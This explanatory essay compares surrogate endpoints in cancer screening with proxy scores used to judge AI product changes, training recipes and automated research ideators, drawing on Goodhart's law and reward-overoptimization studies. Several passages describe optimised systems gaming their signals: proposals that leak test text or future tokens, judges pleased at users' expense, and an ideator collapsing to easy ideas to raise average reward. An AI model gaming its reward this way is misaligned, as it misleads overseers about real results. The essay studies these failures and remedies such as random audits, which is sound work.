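Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, argue that trial-level correlation is an unreliable test of a surrogate. They simulated cancer screening trials that used the number of cancers diagnosed at an advanced stage as the surrogate. When screening saved lives entirely by reducing that number, the correlation between its effects on advanced cancers and on deaths was only 0.61 (R-squared 0.37). The correlation was still 0.41 when screening reduced the number of advanced cancers without saving anyone.

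Few people in a screening trial die from any one cancer, so chance makes the estimates imprecise and weakens the correlation even for a perfect surrogate. Chance can also make a useless surrogate correlate with deaths. If one group happens to include more people with advanced cancer that screening wouldn't have caught, it will have both more advanced diagnoses and more deaths.

Sasieni and colleagues give another example of a correlation that would mislead. Across well-run screening trials, the share of invited people who attend might predict the reduction in deaths, but it would not be a useful predictor in a new trial with excellent attendance and enormous delays in diagnosis. They recommend starting with a causal account of how screening works and testing its weak points in separate studies.

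Their criticism is strongest for screening, where there have been fewer than 60 suitable trials in total and few of any one test. Drug developers often have more trials to compare, and statisticians can correct for some of the noise. But the attendance example applies to any surrogate, because even many past trials cannot reveal a problem that only the next treatment has.

### The same test for changes to AI products

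Companies that build products on language models face a similar choice. They can test a change offline, by running the new version on a set of tasks and scoring the answers, often with another language model. Or they can run an A/B test, a randomised trial in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Offline tests are quicker, but A/B tests measure what users do, which is what the companies care about.

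Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, treats the offline score as a surrogate and each product change as a treatment. Developers usually validate a score by checking that the judge agrees with human raters. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, argues that they should check whether past changes that raised the score also improved A/B test results. He proves that a score can pass this check without meeting Prentice's condition, and vice versa.

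The proof consists of two constructed examples. In one, each change affects users only through the score, so the score fully captures its effect:

| Change | Effect on the score | Effect on the outcome of each point of score | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +½ | +1 |
| D | +2 | −½ | −1 |

If the four kinds of change are equally common, half of those that raise the score by one point do harm, as do half of those that raise it by two. A developer who knows only the score learns nothing about whether to release the next change. This could happen if, for instance, longer answers helped users of one feature and annoyed users of another.

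In the other example, every change raises the score and the outcome by the same amount, but through separate mechanisms. The score predicts each change's effect on the outcome perfectly, even though the score does not affect the outcome. A measurement off the causal pathway can therefore be a useful surrogate, as long as future changes continue to move it and the outcome together.

That proviso is Schultzberg's strongest assumption. He requires past changes and the next one to be independent draws from the same population, so that the earlier relationship still holds. Training an AI system to raise the score makes this assumption especially hard to defend. Even without such training, developers can violate it by pooling unlike changes. Suppose minor edits tend to lower both the score and the outcome by about three points, while changes of model tend to raise both by about three. In Schultzberg's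 example, R-squared is 0 within each group and 0.81 when he combines them. The combined figure reflects the difference between the groups and doesn't help a developer choose between two minor edits.

Noise has the opposite effect. If *κ<sub>S</sub>* and *κ<sub>Y</sub>* are the shares of the variation in measured effects on the score and on the outcome that reflect real differences between changes, then in a large sample

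$$R^2_{\text{measured}} = \kappa_S \times \kappa_Y \times R^2_{\text{true}}$$

With shares of 0.8 and 0.5, a true R-squared of 0.6 would appear as 0.24. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known measurement error. The correction can't remove a bias in the judge, and testing more tasks would only make the biased estimate more precise. In one of his examples, a judge is 3 percentage points less likely to recognise a good answer when it comes from the new version, which turns a real gain of 2 points into an apparent loss of 0.25.

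Schultzberg then derives a rule that releases a change if the score rises enough, drops it if the score falls enough, and otherwise sends it to an A/B test. In an invented case with a true R-squared of 0.6 and a tolerated error risk of 10%, the rule releases 14% of changes and drops 6%. The other 80% still need an A/B test, even though the surrogate accounts for more than half of the variation.

He tried the method on 183 headline changes from the archive of Upworthy, a website that had tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the click rate. R-squared was 0.023 after correcting for noise. Under the rule, a headline could be released untested only if its rating rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 required an A/B test.

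This is weak evidence about offline tests in general. Clarity and clicks are different goals, and a vague headline may attract clicks because readers want to know more. Schultzberg chose the mismatch to show that a precise measurement can still be a poor predictor. The more useful result is that the rule allowed no releases, because a less careful developer might have trusted a score with so little random error.

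### Random audits

Once a company adopts such a rule, it stops running A/B tests on the changes with the highest scores, so it has no outcome data on the releases that depend most on the surrogate. If large gains in score stop helping users, the remaining A/B tests may not show it, because they cover only changes with middling scores. Similarly, drug developers who abandon every drug that leaves the surrogate unchanged get no outcome data on those drugs.

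Schultzberg's remedy is to randomly choose some of the changes that the rule would release and run an A/B test on them anyway. If developers audited only the changes they had doubts about, the results wouldn't represent the rest. The audit need not delay the launch, because the company can release the change and keep the old version for a small share of users. It can audit rejected changes in the same way.

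In his simulation, a company considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period on, raising the true score beyond a certain point makes the outcome worse, as might happen if developers learned to please the judge instead of the users. About 6% of released changes are harmful before the seventh period. The share then rises to 31%, or roughly six harmful releases per period, although the rule was supposed to keep it at or below 10%.

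A statistical monitor on the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs. When the company audited 40% of its releases, the same kind of monitor detected it in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after it began. After a detection, the company went back to testing every change. Harmful releases after the break fell from 59 to 23 per run.

Auditing 40% of releases is expensive, and Schultzberg leaves the best rate open. A lower rate would still produce representative results but would take longer to reveal a problem. Companies that release many changes can use a lower rate, because even a small share gives them plenty of outcomes to check. A company that releases few changes may have to audit most of them, which would remove most of the saving that made the surrogate attractive.

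## What each failure does to a system rewarded for quick results

At Upworthy, people wrote the headlines, and a score could only affect which ones were released. Developers of a hypothesis generator can also use the score as a reward, which makes the system more likely to produce the kinds of proposals that scored well. The four failures then affect what the system proposes as well as which proposals pass.

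### One training idea for each failure

Suppose a hypothesis generator proposes changes to how engineers train language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text. Engineers test each proposal by training a small model, with 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), for an hour. The intermediate signal is how much the proposal lowers the small model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text that wasn't used in training. The final outcome is how much the proposal improves a model a thousand times larger after months of training.

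One proposal is to cut the learning rate steeply just before the hour is up. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Large steps speed up learning but keep the parameters jumping around good values, so the loss falls quickly once the steps get smaller. The small model therefore scores well, but it has learned no more than it would have under the standard recipe. Engineers already cut the rate at the end of a full training run, so the large model gains nothing. This proposal is an example of failure A, as is the imaginary drug that cleared PSA from the blood.

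Real training runs show a similar effect. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared optimisers, the procedures that turn a model's errors into changes in its parameters. Some optimisers overtook others as the learning rate fell, so a comparison before the end of training could favour the wrong one. Some published gains also came from comparison with a poorly tuned baseline. Tuning only the learning rate in a widely used recipe made AdamW, the standard optimiser, up to twice as fast.

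Another proposal is a new optimiser that lets a model learn more from the same text. Wen and colleagues found that AdamW needed 1.4 times as much text as the best newer optimisers to reach the same loss in models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. Three-quarters of the advantage disappeared as the model grew twelvefold. This would be failure B if other limits, such as text quality, mattered more in larger models, but the experiments did not establish the cause of the decline.

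In an example of failure C, the generator proposes adding long mathematical proofs to the training text. A small model can't follow them, so its score doesn't improve and engineers drop the idea, although a large model might have learned to reason better. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some benchmarks (standard tests), only models trained with a lot of computing power do better than chance.

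The proposal for failure D is to repeat a small collection of well-written text 36 times. A small model keeps learning from the repetition, but a larger one has more room to memorise the text and may then do worse on new text. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports such a reversal for text from Wikipedia. Models with 35 million parameters had a lower loss with 36 repetitions than with 24. At 80 million parameters, the loss was 0.139 nats lower with 24 repetitions, so the model with 36 typically gave the correct next token about 13% less probability. If memorisation is the reason, the harm comes from a process that barely occurs in the smaller model.

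### How far the comparison with medicine holds

The mapping from medicine to AI is an argument by analogy. The causal reasoning carries over because it doesn't depend on biology. But torcetrapib's failure isn't evidence that a short training run will mislead anyone, and the drug trials can't show how often such runs do.

The match is exact for the treatment effect. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a change to a training recipe as

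$$\tau = E[\,y(a) \mid \psi\,] - E[\,y(\varnothing) \mid \psi\,]$$

where ψ is the recipe, *y(a)* is the outcome with change *a*, and *y(∅)* is the outcome without it. Randomised trials estimate the same quantity for drugs. Engineers can even run a cleaner experiment, because they can train two models that differ only in the change and repeat the comparison as often as they can afford. The doubt begins when they apply the small model's result to the large one. König and colleagues point out that small runs alone cannot settle whether it applies, so somebody has to train larger models.

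Prentice's condition of full capture also applies unchanged. Once engineers know a proposal's score, knowing the proposal itself shouldn't change their forecast for the large model. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar condition for AI models that predict heart failure from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers hope to use these predictions as surrogates in treatment studies. Dean's team says nobody can test the condition without data on final outcomes.

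Other parts of the analogy are looser. A training run has no disease, and the nearest equivalent is whatever keeps the model from doing better. People may disagree about what that includes, so the line between failures B and D is partly a matter of labelling. The small and large models are also different objects, whereas investigators in a drug trial measure blood pressure and count strokes in the same patients, so testing a drug on mice is a closer parallel.

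Small runs can be good surrogates. König and colleagues cite developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computing power. Such predictions often fail when developers change the training recipe, such as the mix of text.

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compares how small and large models rank different mixes of training text. The rank correlation, which is 1 when both sizes produce the same order, was below 0.75 with the usual learning rates and above 0.92 with much lower ones. Engineers can therefore improve trial-level surrogacy by changing how they run the test. In medicine, Buyse and colleagues describe trial-level surrogacy as rarer than a correlation between surrogate and outcome across individual patients. Even a high rank correlation across one set of mixes doesn't show that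 the ranking will hold once a system searches for mixes that score well.

### The four failures in one formula

Let *S* be a proposal's signal and *Y* its final outcome, both measured as improvements over the average proposal. A simple model of the two is

$$S = g + e + \text{noise}$$

$$Y = b\,g + u - h$$

Here *g* is the gain on the pathway that the small run measures. The other terms correspond to the four failures.

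| Term | Meaning | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* | Gain in the signal alone | A | Cutting the learning rate just before the score |
| *b* | Share of *g* that carries through to the large model | B | An optimiser whose advantage shrinks |
| *u* | Benefit that the signal misses | C | Proofs that only a large model can use |
| *h* | Off-target harm | D | Repetition that a large model memorises |

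Suppose also that harm tends to accompany gains in the signal alone, so that *h* = *k* × *e*. The learning-rate proposal would have this property if engineers used the early cut in a long run, because the large model would take tiny steps for most of its training. The assumption won't fit every proposal. Harm unrelated to the signal would lower the value of some ideas without making high scorers any worse than low scorers.

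Let all the remaining terms be independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero. The expected outcome is then a straight-line function of the signal, and its slope is the covariance of *Y* and *S* divided by the variance of *S*. Only *g* and *e* appear in both equations. The first contributes *b* × var *g* to the covariance. The second raises the signal and lowers the outcome, so it contributes −*k* × var *e*. The slope is therefore

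$$\frac{b\,\mathrm{var}(g) - k\,\mathrm{var}(e)}{\mathrm{var}(S)}$$

In an invented case, 60% of the measured gain carries through to the real outcome (*b* = 0.6), and each unit of *e* does 0.3 units of harm (*k* = 0.3). The variance of *g* is 1 and the variance of the noise is 0.5. Engineers score 1,000 ideas and adopt the one with the highest score. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The table compares the generator before and after training raises the variance of *e* from 1 to 4.

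| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of *e* | 1 | 4 |
| Variance of *S* | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Slope of expected *Y* on *S* | 0.12 | −0.11 |
| Signal of the best idea in 1,000 | 5.12 | 7.60 |
| Part of that signal from *g* | 2.05 | 1.38 |
| Part from *e* | 2.05 | 5.53 |
| Part from noise | 1.02 | 0.69 |
| Expected outcome of the best idea | +0.61 | −0.83 |

The developers would see the best score rise by almost half, but the idea they adopted would go from helping the large model to harming it. An idea drawn at random would have an expected outcome of zero, so after training they would do better to ignore the signal. The slope changes sign when the variance of *e* reaches *b* × var *g* / *k*, which is 2 in this example, and the developers could not detect that point from the scores alone.

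### What optimisation adds to a single test

A company that tests one drug on a surrogate faces the four failures once, but a system that produces thousands of proposals and learns from their scores makes them worse in several ways. First, it selects lucky results. Before training, noise adds nothing to the average idea's score, but it accounts for about a fifth of the best score among 1,000 ideas. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but a team chosen this way will be less exceptional in ability than in height.

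Engineers can remove the noise by repeating the small run, which would lower the winner's expected signal from 5.1 to 4.1. The part from *e* would remain, because the learning-rate trick raises the signal in every run. They can also correct for selection by multiplying the signal by the slope, which correctly forecasts +0.6 for the untrained generator. But they have to estimate the slope from earlier ideas. If they applied the old slope of 0.12 after training the generator, they would forecast +0.9 for an idea whose expected outcome is −0.8.

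More selection alone does not cause that reversal. Taking the best of a million ideas from an untrained generator gives an expected signal of about 7.7 and an expected outcome of +0.9. Training the generator gives almost the same signal, 7.6, but an outcome of −0.8. An engineer who saw only the signal couldn't tell the two cases apart.

The difference arises because the class of interventions changes. A reward based on *S* favours *e* and *g* equally, and tricks that raise only the signal may be easier to find than real improvements. Training a real system would probably raise the average of *e* as well as its spread, and each unit increase in that average would lower the average outcome by another 0.3.

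Developers therefore face the problem Fleming calls bridging, which is judging whether a surrogate that held for earlier interventions will hold for a new kind. After Fleming's talk at the Institute of Medicine, Richard Kuntz asked whether testing many kinds of intervention could reduce this uncertainty. Fleming replied that agreement across classes with different mechanisms would support a surrogate, but that blood lipids had seemed to have that support until torcetrapib. New drug classes arrive over years, while a generator's proposals can change with every round of training.

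Optimisation also makes missed benefits harder to find. Suppose *u*, the benefit that the signal misses, has a variance of 1. Engineers who could measure *Y* directly would find an idea worth about 3.9 among the first 1,000, but choosing by *S* gives them one worth 0.6 on average. As with abandoned drugs, nobody retests the rejected ideas. Someone can still return to an abandoned drug, but a generator that gets no reward for a certain kind of idea may stop proposing it.

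### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for merit also selects for luck, as when the best of 1,000 ideas owes part of its score to noise. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases where the measure no longer relates to the goal as it did before. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary winds but read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching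 them anything. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different goals. In the standard story, colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them.

These categories only partly match Fleming and DeMets's list, because they describe how optimising a measure spoils it, while Fleming and DeMets described how a single treatment can mislead. Failure A is closest to causal Goodhart, since the learning-rate trick changes the score the way the teacher changes the grade. Failure B resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, because the final outcome depends on things the measure doesn't track. Off-target harm behaves like noise when it is unrelated to the score, but it can become extremal Goodhart when it grows faster than the benefit, as may have happened with high doses of epoetin. Failure C has no close equivalent, because Goodhart's law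 is about measures that look too good.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that the four kinds of failure tend to appear in order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and then adversarial. If so, a signal that passes every check under modest optimisation can still fail when optimisation gets stronger.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such a failure. A reward model predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use its scores to train language models. The team treated one large reward model as the true judge and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against an imitation, either by generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the best score, or by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. With enough optimisation, the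 true score rose and then fell. When they kept the best of *n*, it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* increases with *n* and measures how far the selected answers differ from the model's usual ones. The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at α/β. The team chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

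Gao and colleagues point out that the true score could never have fallen if the imitation's errors had been independent, normally distributed noise. They attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger imitations had a smaller β, so their true scores fell less under optimisation.

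Training on a substitute reward does not always end up lowering the true one. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained simple agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids, on a reward that differed from the true one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. In their geometric explanation, an agent can often improve both rewards at first, but eventually it reaches a limit on what is possible in its world. It can then raise the substitute reward further only by moving along that limit, which may take it away from the true goal. They propose stopping training before that happens.

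### When a few errors are enormous

Selection alone did no damage in the worked example because normally distributed errors are rarely very large. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied how other error distributions affect the goal among the highest-scoring candidates. They write the measure as the goal plus an error and assume that the two are independent.

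With normal errors, the correlation between measure and goal among top candidates shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly, and the goal keeps improving as selection gets stricter. If the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, which produces large values more often than a normal one, the goal eventually stops improving. This is a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further selection neither helps nor harms. In the strong form, further selection does harm. That can happen when the errors follow a power law, under which enormous values are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. An extreme score is then more likely to come from one huge error than from an exceptionally good candidate.

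Software bugs could produce errors of this kind. Suppose a bug in one training idea in 1,000 copies the test text into the training data, so that the idea receives the maximum score whatever its merits. The other ideas behave as they did in the worked example before training, and an idea that leaks the test text has an expected outcome of zero.

| Ideas scored | Chance that at least one leaks | Expected outcome of the winner |
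|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 0.00 |

Scoring more ideas helps at first and then makes the result worse, even though the generator hasn't changed. *Embedded Agency* describes a partial remedy called quantilisation, or choosing at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of options instead of always taking the one with the highest score. With 1,000 ideas, a random choice from the top ten would have an expected outcome of about 0.46, twice that of the highest-scoring idea. But the method depends on a set of options with few bad errors. The untrained generator might supply one, but a generator trained on the signal might not.

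El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when errors follow a power law and the goal has an upper limit. If ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal, choosing a smaller fraction than

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$$

can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.99 would justify choosing the top 14%. Choosing the top 1% would require 0.99995, and one idea in 1,000 would require 0.9999995. No early experiment is likely to be that accurate.

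These figures apply to one kind of error, and the results can be much better under other assumptions. If the value of ideas also follows a power law, with a heavier tail than the errors, the measure works very well at the highest scores. That might be true of research, where a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. Even when the errors had the heavier tail, harm in one of the paper's examples began only when selecting about one candidate in four million.

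Independence is a strong assumption, because the size of an error may depend on how good the idea is. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, their result has the same slope as the formula above, which is the covariance of goal and measure divided by the variance of the measure. They show that the goal keeps rising under selection if it varies more than the error, and they call this case benign.

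The worked example doesn't meet that condition. Before training, the error (*S* − *Y*) varies more than the goal, yet the slope is positive, so the condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. After training, the slope is negative, and choosing the highest scores makes the outcome worse even with no heavy tail. Dependence between the error and the goal is enough to cause this, because the proposals that inflate the signal also do harm.

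Majka and El-Mhamdi also study heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest when the goal is small. As the required score *m* rises, the expected goal falls towards its minimum in proportion to 1/*m*<sup>*b*−1</sup>, where a larger *b* now means a lighter tail. Doubling the required score divides the expected goal by four if *b* is 3 and by eight if *b* is 4. In this case a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, so developers can't judge a signal's safety from the size of its rare errors alone.

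### Drugs do not adapt to the test

In medicine, a surrogate usually fails by accident, because a drug's effects don't depend on which surrogate investigators choose. Flecainide would have slowed the heart's electrical signal whether or not anyone counted extra beats. Drug companies do adapt to surrogates, as they did when they pursued HDL cholesterol, but they adapt over years and with a large trial for each drug. A hypothesis generator in training adapts to its reward signal continuously, and it can learn to use any flaw in that signal that raises its score.

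This can happen without any intention to deceive. *Embedded Agency* argues that a large enough space of options will contain some that work as adversarial strategies, and that a powerful search can find them. A code-writing generator might produce a proposal that reads the test text because similar code scored well before. Gao and colleagues did not expect manipulation in their experiments because their models, from the GPT-3 series, were too weak. Current systems are far more capable.

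Developers have some advantages over drug companies. They can test a bad recipe without hurting a patient, change the signal when they find a flaw, and try promising ideas on models of several sizes. They may also need fewer final results than one would expect. In the worked example, if *u* again has a variance of 1, developers would have to test about 100 randomly chosen ideas in large runs before the negative slope after training stood out clearly from chance. If they instead tested the signal's top choice from each of ten separate sets of 1,000 ideas, the average outcome would be about −0.8, with a standard error of 0.4. Developers could therefore learn from ten large runs that the signal had begun to select harmful ideas, but they would learn nothing about the good ideas it had rejected.

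## Language models rewarded on small machine-learning experiments

Researchers first judged AI-generated research ideas by asking experts how promising they looked. Those opinions predicted results poorly, so developers began running the experiments and using the scores as the reward. A language model trained this way raised its average score, but largely by proposing simple ideas that were easy to carry out.

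### From opinions to experiments

In an earlier study, experts had rated a language model's ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether such ideas also led to better research. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. A system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts the other 19. The participants spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote short papers about them. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from the AI system, scored the finished projects from 1 to 10.

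| Average score | AI ideas, before and after the experiments | Human ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 → 4.7 | 4.9 → 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 → 3.9 | 4.4 → 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 → 4.1 | 4.8 → 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 → 3.4 | 4.6 → 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas began ahead on every measure and finished behind, although with only 43 projects the final difference could be due to chance. The team assigned ideas at random, so the fall can't be explained by picking ideas that had scored high by luck.

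This is partly because participants had to make some AI ideas cheaper to test. In six of them, participants replaced human judgments of a model's answers with automatic scoring. But the AI ideas still lost significantly more when the team excluded those six. A more important reason seems to be that the first reviewers often assumed the method would work, while reviewers who had the results could point to small gains, missing comparisons and high computing costs.

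An expert's opinion of an untested idea is a surrogate for how well the idea works. In this study it was a weak surrogate even at the individual level, because scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases. This most closely matches failure A, since an idea can sound exciting for reasons unrelated to whether it works. The evidence covers only new ways of prompting language models, and the final scores were still reviewers' opinions, though better informed ones.

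### An automated laboratory with two tasks

Having a researcher spend 100 hours on each idea is far too slow for training a hypothesis generator. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, therefore built a system that carries out ideas automatically. One language model, the ideator, describes an idea in ordinary language. A coding model takes the description and an existing program and writes ten versions of the necessary change. If a version doesn't fit the program, the coding model gets the error log and up to two chances to revise it. The system then runs the first version that fits and returns a score.

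The team gave the system two tasks. In the pre-training task, the ideator proposed better ways to train a model with 124 million parameters to predict web text. Each test lasted 25 minutes on eight GPUs (the chips that train AI models), and the reward was 1 divided by the final loss. The task comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to reach a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible, so the team also timed how long its best recipe took to reach that loss.

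In the post-training task, the ideator proposes ways to improve how a 1.5-billion-parameter model, already trained on text, is taught mathematics. The standard method, GRPO, has the model answer each problem several times and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The ideator's reward is the highest accuracy the model reaches on validation problems within a fixed training time.

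During early development, some proposals improved the pre-training score by letting the model see the future text it was supposed to predict. This was an error in the measurement itself, and the team fixed it by making the model predict one token at a time in the final test.

### What the search found

The team first used evolutionary search, which left the ideator's parameters unchanged. In each of ten rounds, they showed the ideator results from earlier rounds and asked it for new ideas and for variants of the ideas that had beaten the baseline. Each round had 50 proposals in the post-training task and 80 in the pre-training task.

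| | Baseline | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training: time to reach the target loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The accuracy gain of 21 percentage points is too large to be luck. Luck could explain the narrow win over the best human, a student in a Stanford course, because the search kept the highest of many scores on the same validation problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found the winning recipe by removing some of GRPO's safeguards against large updates and then tuning the settings. Si and colleagues note that the simpler method was better in this setup. It might not be better for a larger model or a longer run.

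In the pre-training task, Claude 4.5 Opus lowered the loss after 25 minutes of training from 3.255 to 3.141. The same recipe reached the contest's target much sooner, so the reward was a good surrogate for training speed in a model of that size. The best human entry was still about nine times faster, but human competitors had been improving their recipes for much longer. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the contest's starting point in early 2024 took the equivalent of 45 minutes, and competitors had cut the time to 3 minutes by January 2025. Their improvements included low-level programming for the chips as well as new training methods. The human lead is therefore better evidence that the model's search had further to go than that its reward was misleading.

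### Why training raised the average but not the best

The team then trained an ideator, Qwen3-30B, on the same rewards. They used GRPO again, this time to make high-scoring proposals more likely. Any proposal whose code failed received a reward of zero.

| | Average reward at the start | Average reward after training | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (68 rounds) | 0.194 | 0.246 | No clear rise |
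| Post-training (40 rounds) | 0.253 | 0.343 | No clear rise |

Meanwhile, the proposals became much less varied. At the start of the pre-training task, 51 of 128 proposals used one of two simple ideas, and by the end 119 did. One was to replace RMSNorm, a standard way of keeping the numbers inside a network within a useful range, with a similar method called LayerNorm. The other was to test a running average of the model's parameters instead of their latest values.

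The size of the rewards helps explain this. A proposal that merely matches the baseline loss of 3.255 earns 1/3.255, or 0.307. The best recipe from the evolutionary search, with a loss of 3.141, would earn 0.318. A proposal that crashes earns nothing, so a crash costs about 27 times as much as the best recipe gains. If *p* is the chance that a brilliant but complicated idea runs, its average reward is higher than that of a safe idea that changes nothing only if

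$$p \times 0.318 > 0.307$$

or *p* > 0.965. An idea as good as the search's best would therefore be a worse bet than a useless one if its code failed more than 3.5% of the time. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, which doesn't solve the problem. Against the initial average of 0.194, the useless idea is ahead by 0.113 and the brilliant one by 0.124, so training would encourage the brilliant one only about 10% more strongly.

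The average reward could also have risen without any improvement in the ideas. If every proposal that ran had matched the baseline, the whole rise in the pre-training task could be explained by the share of proposals that ran increasing from 63% to 80%. The true shares were probably different, because many proposals that ran made the model worse. But most of the reward depended on whether the code worked, so the ideator could raise its average just by proposing easier code.

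Si and colleagues found direct signs of this. During the first 20 rounds, the 30% of proposals with the longest reasoning failed more often than the 30% with the shortest, presumably because those with longer reasoning were more complex. As training went on, the ideator's reasoning became much shorter, whereas training on mathematics problems often makes a model's reasoning longer.

### Good ideas that may have scored zero

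Giving zero reward to ideas that are hard to implement resembles failure C, because a useful idea can score no better than a useless one. As with interferon gamma, a developer who trusted the measurement would give up on something that might work. But patients in the interferon gamma trial received the drug, whereas these ideas were never carried out. A closer medical parallel would be recording a drug as ineffective because its manufacturer had failed to make it.

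There is good evidence that the score depended on which model wrote the code as well as on the idea. In the post-training task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran when it wrote the code itself, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 wrote it. Half of the ideas that could have earned a score would therefore have received zero simply because a different model wrote the code.

It is much less certain that any of the proposals that scored zero were excellent ideas. To find out, someone would have to implement a sample of them properly and test them. The evolutionary search offers a hint, because its ambitious ideas did worse on average but sometimes produced the best result. In the pre-training task, GPT-5's proposals for new methods had an average loss of 3.894, compared with 3.254 for its proposals to adjust existing settings, but its best new method reached 3.170 and its best adjustment 3.195. Part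 of that advantage arose because 85% of GPT-5's proposals were new methods, which gave them more chances to include the best result.

The training objective could have caused the collapse even if all the code had run. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, which a model can do by repeating one reliable answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the same loss of variety in models trained on other tasks and attributes it partly to this objective.

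These two explanations suggest different remedies, and language models differed on which to try. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) asked models to choose the next step after results like these. It counted building a better coding system as the correct answer, based on the researchers' own plans. GPT-OSS 120B chose that, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change the learning objective, on the grounds that more than 90% of ideas already ran. That figure comes from strong models in the pre-training task, so it doesn't show that complex ideas rarely crashed. Claude's answer is still reasonable, because a better coding system would leave in place an objective that favours safe ideas.

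Si and colleagues tried three quick remedies in the post-training task: showing the ideator earlier results, rewarding longer output, and penalising proposals that resembled those of the previous round. The length reward kept the reasoning long, but the total reward stopped rising. The similarity penalty kept proposals varied without markedly improving scores. The team stopped these runs early, so the results are weak evidence that such remedies can't work.

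### Rewarding the best result instead of the average

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed the objective itself. They argue that a discovery needs only one excellent solution, so a system can afford a poor average. Their objective gives extra weight to high rewards. Divided by β to keep it in the same units as the reward *R*, it is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log E\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

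where E is the average over proposals and β sets how strongly the objective favours the best ones. When β is close to zero, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as β grows it approaches the highest reward. Suppose a safe idea always earns 0.31, while a risky one earns 1 in a tenth of attempts and nothing in the rest.

| | Safe idea | Risky idea |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.31 | 0.10 |
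| New objective, β = 1 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| New objective, β = 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

The right β depends on how far apart the rewards are. With the pre-training rewards above, β would have to be above about 62 for an idea that matched the search's best when it ran, but crashed half the time, to beat a safe, useless idea. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that no fixed value worked well across their tasks, so their method adjusts β as it goes.

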